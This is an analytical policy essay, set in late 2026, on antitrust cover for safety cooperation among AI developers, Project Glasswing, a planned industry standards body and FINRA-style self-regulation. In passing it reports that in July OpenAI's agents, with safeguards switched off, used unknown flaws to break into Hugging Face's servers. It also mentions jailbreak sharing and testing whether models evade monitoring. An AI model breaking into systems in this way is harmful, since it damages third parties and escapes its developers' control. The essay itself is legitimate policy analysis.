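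Neither report described a law. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on one text. In November the argument over that text was mostly about chip exports to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lawmakers hope to pass the bill by the end of the year (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

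At the start of December 2026, AI companies had no new exemption, and it was unclear whether the final defence bill would contain one. If it does not, the separate bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. This may help, since Schiff and Whitesides are Democrats and Whitesides co-chairs a new bipartisan group of House members who plan to write AI legislation. However, the new majority has promised to investigate AI companies and may not want to reduce their legal risks at the same time.

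### The case for legal cover

Schnabel and Crane give the most detailed argument for the bill in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They are advocates, as they disclose, and developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. They argue that antitrust analysis depends so heavily on the facts of each case that a company lawyer cannot tell researchers in advance that they may call their counterparts at a rival. A busy researcher who must wait for a legal review may not make the call. The problem may be worse at a start-up, which has fewer lawyers and does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

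They also think that the existing protections are too slow or too formal. Like Felstead, they doubt that the notification procedure for joint research suits informal contact, and they add that a business review letter often takes months. They would welcome new guidance, which could come sooner, but it would not bind the states or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who have already sued.

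There is a precedent in cybersecurity. The 2014 policy statement on sharing cyber threat information left enough doubt that Congress passed an antitrust exemption 20 months later. Schnabel and Crane concede that the 2015 law may not have changed much about what companies were allowed to do, but say it made the limits far clearer. They give no figures on whether companies shared more afterwards, which would have been the best evidence for passing a similar law now.

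Their argument for joint delays is different, because it rests on a benefit that one company cannot get alone. Suppose three American developers have equally capable new models, and a Chinese developer could copy any of them by distillation. If two developers restrict access to trusted partners for 90 days but the third releases its model publicly on day 10, the Chinese developer can start copying then. The other two have lost 80 days of sales and gained almost no time. A joint restriction would give all three the full 90 days. The same reasoning applies to government testing. A company might be willing to give officials 90 days with a new model instead of the 30 that a recent executive order requests, but not if its rivals would use the other 60 days to win its customers.

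This is a good argument for coordination, but it holds only if distillation is an important source of Chinese progress, which Toner doubts. It also does not show that the companies should choose the length of the delay themselves. A government that wants 90 days of testing could require it of every developer, and the companies would not need an antitrust exemption to comply.

Amodei asked for government help in September. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes him as wanting the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his request as a narrow waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety measures. Later industry requests may have been broader. On 7 October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*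 (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

### Why officials are reluctant

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. He thought AI companies were asking for barriers to entry, and added, "That sure sounds like moat digging." He objected to combining exemptions with new regulation, which could let the leading companies agree on demanding rules and then have the government impose them on everyone else. This objection is weaker when companies only share jailbreaks, because that imposes no rules on anyone.

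Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, reached a similar conclusion from the political left. According to Mondaq, she argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products and contain no exception for AI. Her argument answers the request for a slowdown better than the request for clarity, because liability for a dangerous product gives a company a reason to take care but does not clarify whether its engineers may warn a competitor. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, addressed that question, saying that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. He also said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products.

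David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, opposes a slowdown because he considers fears of existential risk exaggerated. He objects to the purpose of a pacing agreement, so his argument would apply even if the agreement were legal. It gives no reason to keep companies from warning each other about an attack. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) instead objects to the companies' motives, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse", and proposes other ways to organise safety talks until Washington provides leadership.

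For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked a politically mixed group of competition specialists whether rivals that coordinate the release of new abilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted the agencies to give guidance or answer requests for business review letters quickly. One pointed to a long history of industry collaborations that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if courts excused harm to competition for benefits such as safety, companies would ask them to do the same for many other social goals. That specialist still wanted guidance, partly because agencies can withdraw outdated advice more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

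Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise thinks that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. OpenAI seems to agree. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared this to airlines' long history of cooperating on safety. He gave no details, but according to Asianet Newsable the talks seemed to concern safety cooperation, not an agreement to slow development. That may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to disagree, since a company can reasonably believe that it would need a waiver to agree on a pause but not to discuss tests.

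### Has fear of antitrust law stopped useful work?

Supporters of the bill say that antitrust law discourages even legal cooperation. This is plausible for exchanges of information, although some companies might use legal risk as an excuse for not helping a competitor. The claim does not apply to a joint pause, which existing law probably forbids outright. To allow one, the bill would have to change the law, not just clarify it.

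The best evidence comes from Meserole, who testified that members of the Frontier Model Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. Rivalry is a poor explanation for their silence, since all of them would have benefited from stopping the copying.

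Meserole runs the exchange that the bill would protect, so he has a stake in it. The caution he describes may have been justified. Companies that discuss how to counter distillation might agree to refuse the same customers, which can be an illegal boycott and could also exclude honest buyers. The bill's information-sharing provision does not permit boycotts. Companies that wanted to jointly block suspected accounts might have to treat the block as a joint limit on the use of AI and notify the Justice Department first.

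Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April, Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, declined to comment specifically on the companies' work against distillation, but said it was something his division monitored in the AI industry. That gave company lawyers good reason to remain cautious.

Other evidence suggests that the law is not the main obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and the three largest developers have exchanged information on distillation and held safety talks. Schnabel and Crane admit that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Much of their evidence about company lawyers comes from off-the-record conversations. They also cite a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, but it only predicted that cautious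 lawyers would be unlikely to allow significant cooperation between ordinary employees. They do not name a safeguard that rivals designed together and then abandoned on legal advice.

The companies were also slow to ask for help. On 17 September, Woodward offered them a meeting with the Justice Department but said that nobody had requested one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The department was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance for new AI threats. Companies that fear the law might avoid asking in case the answer is unfavourable, so their silence does not prove they were unconcerned. But a company that believed a catastrophe was possible within a year, and that only antitrust law kept it from helping to prevent one, would have had a strong reason to accept. Koenig's report three weeks later suggests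 that some companies had by then approached regulators.

Even a complete exemption from antitrust law might not satisfy company lawyers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* identifies other legal risks, including trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders. A shareholder might sue over a delay that reduced profits, and the bill would not protect the directors.

The Frontier Model Forum could help to separate the effect of the law on sharing from that of rivalry. The 2015 Act probably protects the sharing of cyber jailbreaks but not of biological ones. If members shared 40 of every 50 serious cyber jailbreaks they found but only 10 of every 50 biological ones, legal risk could explain the difference, because the companies are equally strong rivals in both cases. However, companies may also share biological methods less freely because a leak could kill people.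 If the Act expires on 11 December, comparing sharing before and after that date would avoid this problem. A sharp fall in cyber sharing, with no change in biological sharing, would suggest that legal protection matters.

### What a business review letter would show

A request for a business review letter would test the claim more directly, because the companies would have to describe their plan. Suppose three developers asked the Justice Department about a plan to share new jailbreaks and technical signs of distillation within one day. They would leave out prices, customer names and release dates, and each would decide alone which flaws to fix and which accounts to close. Smaller developers could join on the same terms.

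| The department's reply | What the companies do | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It does not intend to sue | They start sharing | Uncertainty about the law had held them back |
| It does not intend to sue | They still do not share | Rivalry, private lawsuits or other legal risks matter more |
| It would sue, or will not say | They wait for Congress | Existing law really does obstruct the plan |

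If the department replied in three weeks, that would weaken Schnabel and Crane's argument that existing procedures are too slow. If it took nine months, companies facing a new attack would have good reason to want permanent protection for this kind of sharing.

The developers could then send a separate request about a joint delay. They might propose to hold back any model that fails an independent test of whether it can evade monitoring, for up to 60 days, and to inform officials of each result. The department has to apply existing law, so a refusal would not show that the delay was a bad idea. Congress would still have a specific restriction to consider, with a trigger and an end date, neither of which the present bill requires. The department normally publishes such requests with its replies, so customers and smaller competitors could also object before the companies began. The bill's notices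 would not give them that opportunity.

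## Who writes the rules, and who is kept out?

A developer can lobby against a proposed law or challenge it in court, but it may have neither option if larger rivals write the rules in a private body. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would write them, who could take part and whom they would protect.

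The joint projects of 2026 differ in who controls them and who takes part. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Open Secure AI Alliance grew very quickly, but without those three companies.

### A head start for chosen defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic offered it to selected organisations for defensive work before the public could use it. Eleven partners joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million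 in free use of the model.

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When the project launched, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. A model can find a flaw in hours, but someone then has to confirm it, write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it. The number of flaws found is therefore a measure of the model's ability, but judging whether the project makes people safer would require knowing how many are fixed before an attacker finds them.

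The security argument for restricting access is that attackers could use the same model. Suppose 1,000 programs each have a serious flaw that the model can find, and partners maintain 400 of them. If everyone gets the model on the same day and attackers reach a quarter of the flaws before anyone repairs them, they break into 250 programs. If the partners get the model 90 days early and repair all 400 of theirs, attackers later break into a quarter of the other 600, or 150. The head start protects 100 programs that partners maintain. Outsiders benefit only if they use those programs, so it makes sense to choose partners whose software almost everyone uses. The benefit shrinks if attackers get an equally good model during the 90 days.

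Glasswing's members share sensitive technical information and best practices, and only they can use a model that Anthropic has described as far more capable than any public one. The opposing argument, published on ProMarket and summarised by AI Central, is that this arrangement could be an illegal restraint of trade, and that AI companies have often exaggerated security risks to justify limiting access. Exaggeration is a less convincing explanation after the July break-in, in which OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face.

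A risk can be real and still give some companies a commercial advantage. When Apple uses Mythos Preview to repair its own operating system, its customers are safer and no competitor unfairly loses a sale. But CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and smaller security companies have to compete with them without the model. ProMarket's argument is much stronger for partners like these.

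American law generally lets a seller choose its customers, a principle the Supreme Court recognised in 1919. Anthropic's decision to supply one company but not another is therefore hard to challenge if it acted alone. Its contracts with partners are agreements, but courts normally judge restrictions between a supplier and its customers under the rule of reason. The legal risk would grow if existing partners helped decide which of their competitors could join, or agreed among themselves how to use what they learned.

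Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing the conditions for joining and a date for wider release. If a small security company met the same conditions as CrowdStrike and still could not join, the security reason for limiting access would look weak.

### A standards authority without a government

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis made on 14 July 2026, when he still ran Google DeepMind. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved effective, models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, and the rest would go to representatives of industry, government and open-source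 developers. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

Other chief executives favored different models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Altman prefers a US-led forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that certifies countries and companies. All three models gave governments a role, but the plan that emerged in September did not.

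The White House also contributed to this change. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

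Without a government overseeing it, SAFA could not safely do everything Hassabis had proposed. If it told three competing developers to slow down together, that would be the kind of pacing agreement American courts would probably condemn.

SAFA's planned tasks are more modest. It would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors, write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, and settle how they should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources and want more tests.

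Accreditation may come too late for the companies that signed the White House Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives 31 December 2026 as their deadline for hiring an external auditor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably choose auditors before SAFA has any criteria for them. SAFA would later have to decide whether to accredit auditors that its own founders had hired, and refusing would embarrass them.

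People under discussion for the leadership include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, are possible scientific advisers. SAFA had not yet approached some of these people. The group is politically balanced and has technical knowledge, but Barnes should have no part in deciding whether to accredit METR, and Christiano would have a similar conflict of interest in any decision about OpenAI.

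### The problem for open-weight developers

李 reports that the planners do not expect to include Meta and many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations. SAFA would decide which later models were capable enough to need evaluation. People in the industry worry that this could create a barrier to entry, and that developers of open models would find it hard to help write the standards.

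Exemption from the first round saves these developers money, but it could leave them without a say while the founders choose the tests. A developer that grows past the threshold two years later would face rules designed around other companies' products. This is a form of raising rivals' costs, and it can happen without bad intentions because people naturally write rules that fit the systems they know.

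Safeguards are the clearest example of how a standard can favor closed models over open-weight ones. Suppose a standard allows a model to complete no more than 5% of a set of hacking tasks. A closed model and an open-weight model both complete 30% without safeguards and 2% with them. The closed model passes because its developer controls the safeguards. Anyone who downloads the open-weight model can remove them, so a careful tester would score it at 30% and fail it. An open-weight model that completes only 4% without safeguards would pass.

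This rule would keep open-weight developers away from the top of the market. It would have a sound safety reason, since a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but it would also help companies that earn most of their money from closed models. Nobody could tell from the rule alone whether safety or commercial interest motivated it. The rule would be easier to judge if open-weight developers had voted on the threshold, and if the body had compared the added danger with the benefit to defenders such as Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to investigate its own break-in.

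On the best evidence available in early December 2026, SAFA was still only a plan. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The name, tasks and candidates come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up yet another organisation.

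### Safety that others can inspect

The Open Secure AI Alliance started from the opposite assumption, that defenders are safer when they can examine and run the tools themselves. It had about two dozen founding members on 27 July 2026 and more than 120 eight days later, including Adobe, BlackRock, Capital One, Cloudflare, Intel and Visa, according to SiliconANGLE. This growth suggests that it is easy to join. The alliance also includes banks and payment companies, which use AI agents, are harmed when those agents go wrong, and have no seats on the Frontier Model Forum's board.

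The alliance's SAFE guidelines, easily confused with SAFA, cover the sharing of incident reports. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation published the draft for public comment. The alliance would warn affected organisations and search the confidential reports for controls that keep failing at different companies. It would base its advice on this evidence rather than on vendors' recommendations.

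SAFA would try to find a dangerous model before its release, while SAFE would try to learn from agents after something has gone wrong. The alliance's members have also contributed code. Okta supplied software that gives each agent an identity, so that a company can check what the agent may do, and Amazon supplied a language for writing such permissions. These tools can limit the damage from a badly behaved agent whichever company built the model, but they cannot stop a developer from releasing a model or training a more dangerous one.

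SAFE is weaker without OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because the best-known incidents of July happened in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. Hugging Face can describe what the attacking agents did to its servers, but OpenAI knows what instructions they had and which safeguards it had switched off. An exchange that hears mainly from victims will learn more about the effects of incidents than about their causes.

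Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, among others, belong to both Glasswing and the alliance. They evidently see no contradiction in using a restricted model while sharing open tools. A company might reasonably want to restrict a model that finds new flaws and publish the software that protects against them. But Nvidia has a stake in the alliance's approach, since its chief executive opposed a new regulator and open models help sell its chips.

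### What gives FINRA its power

SAFA's planners modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, the companies that buy and sell shares and other investments for customers. FINRA is a self-regulatory body, an industry-run organisation that writes rules for its members and may test or punish them. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and settles disputes. Members' fees fund this work.

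Federal law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA can fine or suspend its members, and a firm it expels can no longer deal with the public as a brokerage. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from its decisions, and firms can then appeal to a federal court. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as self-regulation under this supervision. The supervision also protects members. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision.

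| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA as planned, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly every firm that trades for the public | Volunteers at first, then every frontier model deployed in the US | Undecided; Meta and many open-source developers outside the first round |
| Penalty | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Eventually, no US deployment without passing | Not set out |
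| Government above it | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Board | More public members than industry members | Independent majority, with open-source seats | Names under discussion |

A voluntary body cannot punish a member by more than membership is worth to that member. Suppose belonging to SAFA brings a developer $100 million a year in extra business from cautious customers. If SAFA fined it $150 million, the developer would be better off leaving. If releasing a model two months early were worth $500 million, the threat of a fine would not delay the release. A brokerage would lose its whole business by leaving FINRA, so FINRA can impose a much larger fine before a firm would consider leaving.

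SAFA could become stronger if large customers, insurers or governments dealt only with its members. A developer would then pay a heavy fine to stay in, but the same restriction would shut out a rival that SAFA had wrongly excluded. Government oversight of FINRA therefore matters to newcomers as well as customers, because it lets someone outside the industry correct an unfair exclusion.

Even with these powers, FINRA has a mixed record. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled complaint over unsuitable investments. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Roughly half lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. So about 72 of every 100 offenders would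 still be working as advisers a year later. Some firms hired many more past offenders than others.

The study shows that compulsory membership and fines leave a good deal of repeated misconduct. It doesn't measure FINRA's effect, because nobody knows how many advisers would have cheated without it, and employers made many of the decisions to dismiss or hire them. The study was possible because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, which customers can also search, but those records are incomplete. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers who had persuaded arbitrators to delete a complaint were about three times as likely as the average broker to get into trouble again, so some of the deleted complaints were probably useful warnings.

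FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, and no single one can do it much harm by objecting to a penalty. SAFA would begin with three founders, so punishing one would mean acting against a third of the companies that created it. Nuclear operators made peer inspection work through INPO with few members, but they shared an insurer and had a regulator that could close a plant.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to supply what SAFA lacks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers should inform safety standards but not set them alone, and that a public authority should make the standards compulsory. It says that developers weakened their own safety commitments over the past year. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes preventing standards from falling below a level already set. This would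 make it harder for a company to relax a limit just before its next model crossed it, but also harder for the regulator to drop a rule that turned out to be useless.

Governments outside the United States may act first. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in September calling for binding oversight to replace corporate self-regulation. The National reports that Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of willing regulators. The declaration does not create a regulator, but the EU could make a private standard compulsory across its large market by writing it into law.

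### Choices that keep a consortium open

A consortium can admit anyone who meets published conditions and still leave some members with no influence. It can also be too open. The steel companies recruited 230 people to vote against plastic tubing in an association that was easy to join. One vote per company, with subsidiaries counted together, would prevent this better than a high entry fee. Fees that rise with revenue would let a start-up join without paying what Google pays.

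Outside members of a consortium's board matter most when the founders do not choose them. A board with three industry members, one open-source developer and five independent experts would have an independent majority on paper. But if the three founding companies choose the experts, they can pick people who already agree with them, and so never need to outvote anyone. Universities, consumer groups and open-source organisations could each choose some of the experts instead. Fixed terms would also help, because an expert who needs a founder's approval to stay on has a reason to go along with that founder.

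Publishing a draft standard lets outsiders look for requirements that only one company's product can meet. The SAFE draft went out for comment. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites industry, government, academia and civil society into a separate project to write a framework for frontier AI by consensus. Writing standards by consensus tends to be slow, a serious drawback when a test can be out of date within months. A standards body could have a small expert group write urgent tests quickly, then require a public review after, say, six months. It would have to keep some test questions secret, but it could still publish the pass mark, the kinds of task and the reasons for choosing them.

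Appeals have to be fast. If a faulty automatic grader fails a start-up's model and the appeal takes six months, competitors may release something better before the start-up wins. A panel with no member companies on it could rerun the disputed part of the test within two weeks. It should also hear appeals from applicants the consortium has rejected, since they have more to lose than a member with a bad score. FINRA's members can appeal further to the SEC, but a company SAFA rejected would have to bring an expensive antitrust case.

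Funding is the hardest of these choices, because testing frontier models takes a great deal of computing power and skilled staff. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, as FINRA's does. Industry funding becomes a problem when a member can stop paying because it dislikes a result. Suppose SAFA had a budget of $100 million, with $30 million from each of three founders and $1 million from each of ten smaller members. A founder could cut the budget by 30% by leaving, compared with 1% for a smaller member, and the staff would know this when they graded the founder's model. A legal duty to pay, as brokerages have, removes the threat. Without one, founders could put several years' contributions into a trust at the start, so that the body could at least finish investigating one of them.
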